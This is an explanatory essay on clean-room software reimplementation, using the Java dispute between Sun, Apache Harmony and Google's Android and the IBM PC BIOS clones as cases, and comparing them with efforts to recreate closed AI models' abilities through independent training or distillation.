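# Clean-room reimplementation after a refused licence: Android, Apache Harmony and open-weight AI models

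## What is a clean-room reimplementation?

A clean-room reimplementation is a new product that does what an existing one does, written by people who have never seen the original's protected code. Software companies use one when they want the functions of someone else's program but cannot get a licence on terms they will accept. *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, gives the typical case of a bank that depends on decades-old software whose supplier has gone out of business or keeps raising the renewal fee.

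The best-known dispute over rebuilt software concerns Java, a programming language with a large library of ready-made routines, which Sun Microsystems released in 1996. Sun would not license Java on terms that the Apache Software Foundation or Google accepted, and both went on to use independently written versions of the library, Apache in its Harmony project and Google in its Android phone system. Developers of AI models are now in a position that looks similar. Some companies sell access to their strongest models without releasing the models themselves, or keep certain abilities off the market, and other developers try to recreate those abilities and publish the result. How similar the two cases really are depends on what programmers copy and what they write afresh when they rebuild software.

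### One Java command

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of named commands through which one program uses another. By 2008 the Java API offered more than six thousand routines, which Java programmers call methods. Sun had sorted them into some six hundred classes, and the classes into 166 packages. A programmer who needs the larger of two numbers does not have to work out how to compare them. She types

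`java.lang.Math.max(4, 10)`

and the computer returns 10. In the US Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021), the ruling that decided the Java dispute, the justices likened such a command to directions for finding a recipe: `java.lang` is the filing cabinet, `Math` the drawer and `max` the recipe.

The command works because the library contains a few lines of code that match it. The trial judge printed them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Copyrightability of Certain Replicated Elements* (2012). Leaving out the closing brackets, they are:

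| Line | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `package java.lang;` | Declaring | Names the package |
| `public class Math {` | Declaring | Names the class |
| `public static int max (int x, int y) {` | Declaring | Names the method and fixes its inputs (two whole numbers) and its output (one whole number) |
| `if (x > y) return x;` | Implementing | Gives back the first number if it is larger |
| `else return y;` | Implementing | Otherwise gives back the second |

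Declaring code names a function and states its inputs and outputs, while implementing code carries the function out. A rebuilder has almost no freedom to change the declaring code. Renaming `max` to `larger`, for example, would break every existing program that calls `java.lang.Math.max`. But a rebuilder could replace both implementing lines with `return (x >= y) ? x : y;`, a more compact way to write the same comparison, and nobody who uses the function would notice.

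`max` is a good example because there are few ways to write it, but it doesn't show how much work an implementation can take. The implementing code for a single task can run to hundreds of lines, and the programmer has to weigh speed against memory and decide how to handle odd inputs. Google's engineers wrote their own implementing code for Android but kept the declaring lines of 37 packages as Sun had written them. Mann, in *Justices validate Google's use of Java platform in Android software code*, compared this to keeping the words "Open Sesame" and building new machinery for the door.

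### Why copyright leaves room for a rebuild

Copyright protects the way an author has written something, but not the idea or method the writing describes. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act states this explicitly. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares legal briefings for the US Congress, traces the rule to *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about a book that taught a system of bookkeeping. Selden owned the copyright in the book, and Baker used the same system with ruled forms of his own. The Court found nothing wrong with that. It reasoned that an exclusive right to a method has to come from a patent, which an inventor gets only after an examiner has checked that the invention is new. Copyright requires no such check and lasts for 95 years, compared with 20 for a patent.

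Computer programs fit awkwardly into this scheme, because a program is a text whose purpose is to make a machine do something. In the 1970s Congress set up a commission to advise on the problem, which concluded that, patents aside, "one is always free to make a machine perform any conceivable process", though nobody is free to take another person's program. Every clean-room reimplementation relies on that distinction. It also relies on the fact that copyright forbids only copying, so a programmer may write similar lines if they have never seen the original.

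The declaring lines pose a legal problem because a compatible rebuild has to reproduce them exactly. In 2012, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that they could not be copyrighted. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court later ruled for Google on fair use without deciding the question.

### The procedure

It is easier to write code independently than to prove that one did, partly because people can copy without knowing it. A court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years earlier. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, a chapter of a legal treatise on software, applies the lesson to programmers who have read the source code of a program they later imitate. Under the treatise's analysis, a programmer who replaces the original program piece by piece probably infringes with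 each intermediate version, even if the final version contains none of the original lines.

The clean room deals with this by dividing the work between people who know the original and people who do not. IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) describes the steps in detail, and the treatise agrees on the essentials.

1. Before anyone opens the original, the company writes a plan. It names the members of each team and lists the documents and tools they may use. It also fixes how the teams will exchange messages. Everyone involved signs an agreement to follow it.
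2. The first team, in the "dirty room", studies the original. Its members may read the source code if it is available, convert the machine code back into something readable, run the program to see how it behaves, or work from the manuals. They then write a functional specification, a full account of what the program does that contains none of its code.
3. A monitor, or an intellectual property lawyer, reads the specification for anything that copyright might cover and sends it back with the problem passages marked. The two sides repeat this until nothing is left to mark.
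4. The second team, in the clean room, writes the new program from the specification. Ideally its members have never seen any part of the original, not even the running product.
5. When the clean team has a question, the monitor gets a copy, and the answer reaches the clean team only after the monitor has read it.
6. The monitor may finally compare the finished program with the original, by eye or with a software tool.

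Most of the tedious work in a clean room is record-keeping. Electronic locks log who entered which room and when, the developers file regular activity reports, and the monitor's file should contain a reply to every question. The company also lists the tools it used, because two programs sometimes resemble each other only because the same tool left the same traces in both, and the list helps the company show this. If protected material does get through, the company removes the people who saw it from the clean team, and in a serious case it starts again with new people. Android had a small leak of this kind, though Google was not running a strict clean room at the time. An engineer brought in nine lines of a function called `rangeCheck` that he had written while working at Sun.

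A clean-room procedure produces evidence that a judge may or may not find persuasive, not legal immunity, and courts have said less about it than its reputation suggests. Digital Law Online cites *Computer Associates v. Altai*, in which the software company Altai discovered that an employee had built parts of a competitor's program into its product and had other programmers rewrite the product under limited clean-room conditions. The court said little about the procedure, but its ruling suggests that such a rewrite is safe if the remaining similarities follow from what the program has to do.

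### The IBM PC's BIOS

IBM began selling its Personal Computer in August 1981 and built it almost entirely from parts that anyone could buy. The exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that links the operating system to the hardware. To run all the software written for the PC, a rival machine needed either IBM's chip, which IBM did not sell, or another that behaved exactly the same way.

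IBM had printed the whole BIOS listing in its technical manual. *Clones*, a chapter from a history of the personal computer industry, describes this as a deliberate trap, because few engineers could credibly claim never to have read code that was in their manuals. In an interview excerpted in Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS*, David Bradley, the engineer behind the BIOS, instead called its use as protection an afterthought and "easy to work around". Bradley was in a better position to know, but the danger to rivals was the same whatever IBM had intended.

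Some firms copied the listing straight from the manual. IBM sued them for copyright infringement, and according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, the lawsuits bankrupted most of the first generation of clone makers.

Rod Canion, co-founder of the start-up Compaq, says in Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion* that the company's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. So one man read the code, worked out what each part did and wrote a specification. A second man, who had never seen the code, used the specification to write Compaq's version from scratch. The Compaq Portable came out in November 1982, fifteen months after IBM's machine, and ran the software that people had bought for the IBM machine.

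The cost of the job is less certain, though a start-up could afford it on either of two accounts. According to *Clones*, it took fifteen senior programmers several months and $1 million. They worked without the listing, feeding the chip inputs and inferring its workings from the outputs. Canion, who was there but was speaking some three decades later, mentioned two software people. He may have counted only the one on each side of the wall and not those who tested the result.

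A second rebuild opened the market to everyone else. Phoenix Technologies, a Boston company, split its engineers the same way, and in May 1984 it began selling the finished BIOS to other manufacturers. *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* gives the legal reasoning that the engineers who wrote the code had never read IBM's manuals, so nothing they wrote could be a copy, however close the match. That is slightly too strong, because a careless specification can pass protected material to those engineers, and the reviewer is there to catch it. Buyers were still satisfied. The chip cost $25, and within three years dozens of companies, including Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, had used it to enter the market without needing clean rooms of their own. IBM later offered its own BIOS for licence and chose Phoenix to handle the business, as Tech Monitor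 reported.

### What the procedure does not cover

A clean room helps a developer defend against the claim that the new code copies the old. It does not protect against patent claims, because a patent covers the invention itself, and someone who builds the same thing without knowing about the patent still infringes it. Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, brought both patent and copyright claims against Android, and Google had to defeat the patent claims separately.

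Trade marks are a separate problem because they protect the names and logos by which buyers recognise a product. Even a strict clean-room rebuild of Java gives its makers no right to sell it as Java.

If the people in the dirty room have accepted terms that forbid them to take the product apart or use it to build a competitor, they breach the contract as soon as they start, and isolating the second team does not cure the breach. Such terms are easy to accept without much thought. For instance, anyone could download the Java API from Sun's website, but only after agreeing to licence restrictions. Reed Smith adds that a company that obtained trade secrets by improper means remains liable however carefully it handled them afterwards.

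### Models, weights and distillation

The AI systems relevant here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has many billions of them. In training, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Later rounds use examples of good answers, or reward the model for solving problems correctly. Programmers don't write the weights by hand, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads the code that implements `max`.

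AI training also complicates the clean room's original use, reimplementing software. Reed Smith describes a developer who rewrote chardet, a long-established Python library, in about five days with an AI coding tool. The old version had a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. The developer wrote a design document, started from an empty project and told the AI not to look at the old code. Less than 1.3 percent of the result matched any earlier version, and he released it under a looser licence. But the model he used, Anthropic's Claude, had already been trained on chardet. It is an open legal question whether such a model can count as a clean team.

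An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi as examples and reserves "open source" for the smaller group of models whose developers also release the training data and code. Open weights still come with licences, some of which allow nearly any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court.

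The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, does not release the weights. Outsiders use the model through an API, which here means commands sent over the internet to the developer's own computers. Customers send and receive text but can't see the weights or code. Withheld capabilities are abilities of closed models that the developer doesn't sell even through an API, or sells only to selected users.

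Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model's answers but not to its weights.

Many recent models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In it they try an approach, check it and sometimes drop it. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace can fill pages and show how to reach that number, so the trace is much richer material for distillation. Developers of closed models now mostly hide these traces.

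## What did Sun refuse Apache and Google, and what did they build instead?

Apache and Google both ended up with versions of Java's library that Sun had not licensed, but they had asked Sun for different things. Apache's volunteers had been writing code for fifteen months when they asked for a set of tests. Google asked for the whole Java platform for use on phones, with permission to give it away, and continued without a licence when the talks failed.

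### Apache and the test kit

The Harmony project started on 6 May 2005, and Apache accepted it twelve days later, according to Apache Incubator's *Apache Harmony Project Incubation Status*. Its volunteers set out to write a compatible version of Java SE 5, the edition of Java for desktop computers and servers, which anyone could use and change under Apache's licence. Sun had not yet refused them anything. On the launch page of Apache Harmony, the founders answered "Not really" when asked whether they were acting because Sun kept its source code closed. They planned to check their work with Sun's test kit and to apply for a free copy, as Apache had already done for a project implementing Java's enterprise edition.

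Apache had reason to expect a licence. Java's specifications come from the Java Community Process, which Sun set up in 1998 and in which companies and individuals agree on what each part of Java should do. Members sign a contract, the Java Specification Participation Agreement (JSPA), which ruled out open-source versions of Java until 2002. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *FAQ* on the dispute, Apache led the campaign to change the terms, and Sun publicly promised that anyone could implement its specifications as open-source software. Java SE 5 was the first desktop edition released under the new terms.

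The test kit mattered for legal as well as technical reasons. Sun's licence for the Java specification let anyone write an independent version free of charge, provided it implemented the whole specification, did not add or leave out anything under names beginning with `java` or `javax`, and passed the test kit. If Apache's version met these conditions, Apache could call it compatible, and its users would receive a licence to the patents that no implementation could avoid, whether Sun or another company that had helped write the specification held them.

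Apache asked Sun for Java's compatibility test kit in August 2006. Sun agreed that a charity should have it for free, but the two disagreed over a "field of use" clause, which limits what people may do with software once they have it. The Apache Software Foundation gave the example of a tested build of Harmony running on an ordinary Dell desktop. A user could run it freely on a desk, but Sun's terms would forbid running it on the same computer inside a closed cabinet, such as a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine.

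The clause makes commercial sense. In a ruling reprinted in the *Appendix* to Google's Supreme Court petition, the appeals court explains that programmers could write Java applications for free, while companies that embedded Java in an electronic device paid a fee. A free, certified Harmony in kiosks and X-ray machines would have competed with those paid licences.

On 10 April 2007 Apache took the quarrel public. Magnusson (2007), in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, accused Sun of protecting part of its commercial business at the expense of Apache's software, and gave it thirty days to offer an acceptable licence or explain in public why it could not. Magnusson ran the Harmony project and represented Apache in the Java Community Process. His legal claim was that Sun was breaking the JSPA in two places:

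- Section 5.B obliges the company that leads a specification to license the unavoidable patents, free of royalties, to every compatible implementation.
- Section 5.C.III forbids that company to impose any condition that restricts a licensee's right to create or distribute an independent implementation.

Sun's clause restricted how people used Harmony, but section 5.C.III mentions only creating and distributing it. Magnusson answered that an open-source licence has to allow every use. Apache could not distribute Harmony under such a licence while Sun limited its fields of use, so in practice the limit on use was a limit on distribution. Sun could also point to the agreement's terms for test kits, which had to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory but were otherwise left to the reasonable discretion of the company in charge. Apache never sued, so no court decided who was right.

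The Apache Software Foundation also argued that dropping the limit for code under Apache's licence alone would not be enough, because that licence lets people pass the code on under other terms, and every other open-source project would still face the limit. Apache thought companies could not use Harmony to escape Sun's fees, because only its own tested build would be certified. A company that changed the code would need its own test-kit licence, and one that wanted the Java name would have to buy the right to use it from Sun. Sun could still have lost some fees, though, because a kiosk maker, for example, might have been happy with an unchanged build and no Java logo.

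Sun replied on a company blog that its priority was to release its own Java as open source, and it did not change Harmony's licence terms. Other members of the Java Community Process were more sympathetic, at least formally. On the committee for desktop and server Java, thirteen members, including Oracle, voted for a resolution to make the process an independent body with a simpler intellectual property policy that would permit "the broadest number of implementations", while Sun abstained.

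After taking over Sun in 2010, Oracle kept the restriction it had voted against. IBM, the largest contributor to Harmony, gave up on the project that October. In *Brief of Former Sun Executive Scott McNealy as Amicus Curiae*, filed with the Supreme Court in support of Oracle, Sun co-founder McNealy (2020) quotes IBM's explanation that neither Sun nor Oracle had ever planned to make the test kit available to Apache. He adds that IBM had a history of disputes with Sun and had tried to buy it. Apache gave up its seat on the committee on 9 December 2010.

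### Google and the phone platform

In 2005 Google bought the start-up Android, Inc. to build a software platform for phones. Mobile networks required phones to run Java, and phone makers typically paid Sun a royalty of less than 30 cents a handset. An internal presentation from July 2005 shows that Google's team was already developing a clean-room version of the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code on a given device. On the same slide, the presenters wrote that Google "must take license from Sun", because networks would certify only phones with Java's coffee-cup logo. They wrote that the issue was whether the virtual machine could be open source, and they did not expect a fight over price.

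On 11 October 2005 Andy Rubin, who ran Android, emailed Google's co-founder Larry Page that Sun's head of mobile Java feared that once Google published its code, Sun could no longer enforce its licences and would lose revenue. Rubin proposed that Google pay for a licence and the test kit, and pass the tests before publishing anything. Every phone maker would then take its own licence from Sun and pay royalties. He noted that Sun had already tolerated open-source projects, including Apache's, in areas where it had no well-defined revenue. Sun's later terms for Apache made much the same distinction, with Java free on a desktop but paid for inside a device.

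Rubin saw two options if Sun said no. Google could abandon its work and adopt Microsoft's C# language and virtual machine, or it could "Do Java anyway and defend our decision, perhaps making enemies along the way". The appeals court later said Google chose the second option after the negotiations reached an impasse. Rubin wrote his email more than seven months before the impasse, so Google already had this fallback in mind while it was still negotiating.

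The talks went well at first. In January 2006 Rubin told Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, that Sun was ready to give up a mobile licensing business worth $100 million a year and build Android as Google's partner. Slides for Google's executives the next month set out a three-year exclusive deal in which Sun would open-source Java as part of Android. The fee was $36 million, within the reported range of $30 million to $50 million, possibly with a share of mobile advertising revenue. By 1 June a Google engineer had written to Rubin that the talks had broken off and asked what that meant for Google's own Java libraries, which he called "half-ass at best".

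Each side blames the other's demands for the failure of the talks. McNealy says that the dispute was not about money and that Google wanted neither to keep Android compatible with Java nor to share its improvements. The appeals court, in its first ruling in 2014, also gave compatibility as the sticking point. Sun promoted Java with the slogan "write once, run anywhere", meaning that a program written on one machine should run on any other. It feared a fork, a version that diverges from the original until programs written for one no longer run on the other. Microsoft had shipped an altered Java in the 1990s, and Sun had sued. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a court quoted a company document that listed killing cross-platform Java as a strategic goal.

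Google wanted phone makers to get the software at no charge and to be able to change it. Requiring each changed version to pass a compatibility test would restrict those changes, but Rubin's email proposed such a test. So either Google's position hardened during the talks or Sun asked for more control than Rubin had offered, and the surviving emails do not show which.

McNealy's claim about money also needs qualifying. On 8 February 2006, as Sun's chief executive, he wrote to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that he supported an open phone system but was worried about replacing the revenue it was likely to "submarine". If Rubin's figure was right, Sun stood to give up about $300 million over three years for a $36 million fee and a possible share of advertising. The licence fee may not have ended the talks, but Sun's income from Java on phones was plainly part of the disagreement.

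Sun had two licences that Google could have signed. Under the commercial licence, a company paid royalties, used all of Sun's code and could keep its changes private. The specification licence was free, but the company had to write its own implementation. Both required the company to pass Sun's compatibility tests. The specification licence probably would not have worked for a phone, because it depended on Sun's test kit, and the kit's terms barred Apache's users from putting Harmony even in a kiosk. Sun had not yet released its own Java code under an open-source licence when the talks with Google ended. Sun was therefore willing to license both Apache and Google, but only on terms they would not accept.

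It is less clear what Google believed about its rights. At the second trial its witnesses testified that programmers commonly reused declaring code as long as they wrote their own implementing code. Jonathan Schwartz, who succeeded McNealy at Sun, agreed under oath. McNealy replies that Schwartz was complaining in private at the time that Google was playing "fast and loose with licensing terms". Rubin's emails do not help Google much either. In March 2006, when a colleague told him about an outside plan for an open-source mobile Java, he wished the planners luck and wrote that the `java.lang` APIs were copyrighted and that Sun's terms for the test kit would taint any clean-room version.

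Google considered a licence again in the summer of 2010. Page and Brin had asked for alternatives to Java, and on 6 August the engineer Tim Lindholm told Rubin that the alternatives all "suck" and that Google needed to negotiate a licence. Oracle sued six days later.

### What Apache built

Apache did not run a clean room with two teams, because it did not need one team to read Sun's code and write a specification for the other. Sun had already published the specification in manuals that print every declaring line with a plain-English explanation and leave out the implementing code. The risk came from the volunteers, because many experienced Java programmers had worked for Sun or one of its licensees, or had looked at Sun's source code.

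Before anyone could add code to Apache Harmony, they had to fill in its *Authorized Contributor Questionnaire*, which divides Java into more than thirty components, such as regular expressions, sound and the compiler. For each one, the volunteer had to declare whether they had ever read, fixed, improved or decompiled the source of an existing version, or moved it to another kind of computer. Having Sun's source file on their computer did not count if they had never opened it, nor did stepping through Sun's code in a debugger without trying to understand it.

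Anyone who answered yes could not work on that component unless the version they had seen was under a compatible open-source licence, or its owner donated the code or gave up in writing any claim on the volunteer's work. A person who had repaired Sun's sound code could still write Harmony's regular-expression code. The form also asked about confidential information and non-compete agreements, and the project kept the answers as public records.

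Under its *Contribution Policy*, Apache Harmony kept its code in a restricted part of its repository and used each person's questionnaire answers to decide which sections they could change. Contributors could submit only work they had written themselves, specifically for Harmony. Code written earlier for another purpose went through a separate process, and the project stored a complete copy before anyone merged it.

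These rules are looser than a clean room with a monitor, because they depend on volunteers remembering and admitting what they have read. The founders also hoped to check Harmony's code by comparing it continuously with other versions, perhaps through an outside firm or even Sun, but they said at launch that they did not yet know how. The team did later act on a small doubt, reissuing a whole build in January 2010 because of the comments in a single source file.

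Companies donated much of the code. Intel contributed a virtual machine and the libraries for windows, buttons and graphics, and the project reused existing open-source components for jobs such as reading XML files. By July 2007, a little over two years after the start, Harmony passed 99.3 percent of the 36,000 tests for Eclipse, a large programming tool written in Java. Some other programs would not start because parts of the library were missing. By February 2011, Harmony covered 99 percent of the Java 5 API and 97 percent of Java 6, and had more than 1.25 million lines of code.

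Apache Harmony's home page qualifies the 99 percent with the words "not compatible, just completed". The percentage measures how much of the API Harmony contains, while Sun's test kit would have checked whether each part behaves as the specification requires. A method can exist and still return the wrong answer for an unusual input. Passing the test suites of popular programs is decent evidence of correct behaviour, but only for the parts of the API those programs use. Without Sun's kit, Apache could not show more than that. It published only milestone builds, the last in September 2010.

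### What Google built

Android has its own virtual machine, called Dalvik, and its own library. Google announced the platform in 2007, and the first phones went on sale the following year. Its library has 168 packages, most of them new and written for phones, but 37 have the same names as packages in Java SE 5. Google chose these because it expected Java programmers to look for those functions under the names they already knew. In its 2012 order the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared the 37 packages in Java with the same 37 in a version of Android called Froyo:

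| | Java SE 5 | Android (Froyo) |
|---|---|---|
| Packages in the whole library | 166 | 168 |
| Packages with shared names | 37 | 37 |
| Classes and interfaces in the 37 | 677 | 616 |
| Methods in the 37 | 6,508 | 6,088 |

Elsewhere the same order gives "over six hundred" classes and "over six thousand" methods for all 166 Java packages, but the comparison shows that these numbers cover only the 37 packages. In 2016 the judge corrected this, putting the whole library at more than three thousand classes and interfaces and more than ten thousand methods. In 2018 the appeals court put the number of methods at over 30,000. Google therefore recreated a little over a fifth of Java's packages and a similar share of its classes.

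In the 37 packages, 97 percent of the lines of code differed from Sun's. The remaining 3 percent were the declaring lines. The appeals court counted 7,000 of them in 2014 and 11,500 in 2018, and by then neither side disputed the larger number.

In the judge's words, Google "wrote or acquired" the 97 percent, and a large part of it came from Harmony. In April 2009 Jesse Wilson, who worked on Android's core libraries, told Harmony's developers that many of those libraries derived from Harmony and that he was trying to bring the two sets of code back together. Nathan (2009) replied by asking him, and anyone else who wanted to contribute, to follow the contribution policy and file the questionnaire.

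Harmony gave Google working code under a permissive licence, but Apache could not pass on rights it did not have. Its licence covered its volunteers' code but not Sun's declaring lines, because Apache's own right to use those lines depended on passing the test kit. At the 2016 trial Google accepted that it had no licence from Sun or Oracle, directly or indirectly.

Android also met none of the three conditions in Sun's specification licence. Google had implemented only part of the specification and left out most of the packages with Java's names, and Android had not passed the test kit. Programs for Android and programs for Java generally do not run on each other's systems, so Android was the kind of fork Sun had feared. The judge noted, however, that if Google had rearranged the same functions under new names, programmers who worked on both systems would have had to learn two sets of commands.

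### How clean was Android?

Oracle had a strong incentive to find copied implementing code. At trial the proven cases came down to one short function and eight files.

The function was the nine-line `rangeCheck`. The former Sun engineer included it in two files for sorting lists, `Timsort.java` and `ComparableTimsort`, and a jury found that it infringed. Somebody copied the eight files more directly, by converting Sun's compiled security files back into readable source code, and Google's developers used the result as test files. The judge found that these files had never become part of Android or reached a phone, but he still held that they infringed. Both sides agreed on damages of zero dollars for the files and `rangeCheck` together.

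Everyone in the case agreed that Google's roughly six thousand method implementations were otherwise free of copyright problems, so Android contained very little of Sun's implementing code.

Google's procedure was much less careful than the small amount of copied code suggests. Harmony's rules would have caught both lapses. Its questionnaire asks about work on existing source code and about decompiling, so an engineer who had written Sun's code could not have contributed to the related component without the owner's written release. Joshua Bloch, who had designed many of Java's APIs at Sun, later worked on the Android team. Hiring such people is normal, but a strict clean room would have kept them away from the matching parts of the library. Google was lucky that so little leaked. It could not have shown a log or a monitor's file to prove that nothing else had, and had to rely on Oracle's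 failure to find more.

During the case, blogs blamed Apache for some of the files on Oracle's list because their headers mentioned Apache. The Apache Software Foundation replied in *Read Beyond the Headers* that `PolicyNodeImpl.java` had never been part of Harmony. Anyone may release code under the Apache licence, so the header showed only which licence somebody had attached to the file. Bloggers could have checked, because Apache published all its sources online.

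Google did copy the 11,500 declaring lines, deliberately and in full. They make up only a fraction of one percent of the Java code in the case, but by copying them Google also took the arrangement of the 37 packages, meaning which methods belong to which class and which classes to which package. In 21 of the packages, even the number of classes, interfaces and methods is the same. Some of this copying was unavoidable, because Java does not work without 62 particular classes in three of the packages, and Oracle conceded that Google could fairly use those. Google could have arranged the rest differently while keeping the same functions, but it kept the arrangement that Java programmers already knew. The Supreme Court eventually ruled that the copying was fair use.

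### Sun opens Java and Harmony closes

In May 2007, a month after Apache's letter, Sun answered demands for a free Java by publishing its own Java code as OpenJDK under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL is a copyleft licence, so companies that shipped an altered OpenJDK had to publish their changes. Sun added an exception so that programs that only use the library can keep their own licences. It also offered the test kit for GPL versions substantially derived from OpenJDK. The offer did not cover Harmony, because Harmony had its own code and was under Apache's licence.

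It is hard to say how far Harmony caused Sun's release of OpenJDK. Harmony's founders had always said they would welcome such a release, but Linux distributors also wanted a free Java, and Rubin had been pressing Sun to open the code since 2005. The release hurt Harmony severely, because companies that wanted a free and certified Java could now use Sun's own, while Apache could offer only an uncertified substitute with a more permissive licence. It also carried a risk for Sun, which acknowledged internally before Android launched that OpenJDK could undermine its sales of Java SE licences.

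OpenJDK did less to hold back Android. The judge noted in 2016 that anyone could have taken the same 37 packages from it without a fee, subject only to what he called lenient conditions. Oracle thought the duty to give away improvements was a serious catch, and it would have bound phone makers who wanted to keep their changes private. Google did not switch to OpenJDK. Oracle later told the court that many of its mobile customers had switched to Android. Among them was Amazon, which it said had licensed Java for its Kindle reader but used Android for the Kindle Fire, then used Android as leverage to get a steep discount from Oracle on the next Kindle. But Sun had forecast a decline in its mobile Java revenue before Android came out, so some of the loss would probably have happened anyway.

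Activity on Harmony fell sharply after IBM moved its developers to OpenJDK in October 2010. The project's chairman, an IBM employee, resigned in March 2011. That autumn he asked the remaining developers whether to retire Harmony, and they voted 20 to 2 in favour. Apache's board closed the project on 16 November, with one director voting against because he or she objected to the timing.

Harmony's code stayed in use after the project ended because phones worldwide were running it. Google replaced the Harmony libraries with OpenJDK in Android 7.0, released in 2016, ten years after its talks with Sun ended. Android now uses Sun's implementing code as well as its declaring lines, under an open-source licence that Sun did not yet offer when Google first asked for a licence.

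## What would count as a refused licence and a clean room for an AI model?

Sun sold its Java code, published the specification and kept control of the test kit, so Apache and Google could take some of these parts without the others. A closed AI model has rough counterparts to the code, the test kit and the commands that other programs use, but none to the specification, which is the main reason the two cases are hard to compare.

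### Matching the parts

| Part of Java | Part of a closed model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring code | Request format of the API | The format does not list what the model can do |
| Implementing code | Weights | Training produces weights, and nobody writes them |
| Test kit | Benchmarks | A good score gives the rebuilder no legal rights |
| Published specification | None | Outsiders learn the abilities from the model's behaviour |

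The request format is the closest match. A program that uses a closed model sends a message with a fixed layout, which has fields for the model's name, the conversation and settings such as the length of the answer. So much software uses OpenAI's layout that makers of other systems copy it. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, for example, documents an open-source program that runs open-weight models and accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Completions and Chat APIs. Customers can often switch to such a system by changing little more than an address and a model name. In its Java ruling, the US Supreme Court quoted a definition of reimplementation as building a system that "repurposes the same words and syntaxes" of an existing one, which fits vLLM well.

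Google got much more from Sun's declaring lines, though, than vLLM's developers get from the request format, because those lines amounted to a list of the functions Google had to write. A chat request shows only that the model takes in text and returns text, whatever the task.

Weights resemble implementing code because they produce the output and the owner keeps them private. But a programmer can write the body of `max` from a one-line description, while a developer can only get weights by training, and two developers who train for the same skill end up with different weights. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), the hidden procedure that turns a customer's text into a reply may involve several models, and so several sets of weights, with other software processing the text before and after.

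Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, take the place of Sun's test kit. Rebuilders can run most of them without asking the closed developer, so they can't end up like Harmony, with finished software and no permission to take the test. Sun's kit mattered partly because passing it brought a patent licence and the right to call a product compatible, and no benchmark does that.

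### Four refusals

Sun was willing to license Java to both Apache and Google, but they could not agree on the terms. Closed AI developers refuse more than Sun did, in four ways that often occur together.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer the weights of Claude or the main GPT models. A company with Sun's commercial licence received all of Sun's code and could alter it, whereas customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can only send requests to these models. OpenAI has published weights for a separate family called gpt-oss.

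They also close access to some users or countries. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted regions were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Other limits depend on the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 goes only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Governments can also refuse access. In June 2026, a US directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

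Customers who do get access must agree not to train competitors. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid using the service to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and separately forbid extracting output automatically. These clauses are the closest parallel to Sun's field-of-use limit, because the customer gets the product but may not use it in the way that would harm the owner most. Apache treated Sun's limit as a reason not to accept the test kit, but AI developers have been more relaxed about such limits. *The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that companies have largely left the term unenforced, and that Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly."

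Finally, they do not publish their methods. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the number of parameters (weights), the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. Sun, in contrast, published a full description of Java long before it released the code.

These refusals affect developers differently. A developer that trains a model independently can ignore the contract terms and the closed access, since they control outputs it does not use. The secret methods slow it down, because it has to repeat experiments that the closed developer has already run. A developer that plans to distil a closed model can manage without knowing how anyone built it, but the contract terms and closed access obstruct it because it needs the model's outputs.

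### How much contact with the original?

Clean rooms limit what rebuilders see of the original. For AI models, the possible kinds of contact run from almost nothing to the model itself:

| Contact with the closed model | What the rebuilder gains | Clean? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the ability exists | A reason to spend money on the attempt | Yes |
| Published methods | Part or all of the recipe | Yes |
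| Outputs | Examples of the skill in use | No |
| Hidden reasoning traces | The steps behind the examples | No |
| Stolen weights or secrets | The model, or the unpublished recipe | No |

Knowing that something is possible is useful in itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough persuades others that they can do it too and should put a lot of effort into reimplementing it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

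The line between published methods and secrets blurs when people gossip or change jobs, which Epoch AI counts among the ways knowledge spreads between developers. A researcher who remembers an unpublished method from a former employer is in much the same position as the engineer who took `rangeCheck` from Sun to Android, except that the concern is trade secrets rather than copied code.

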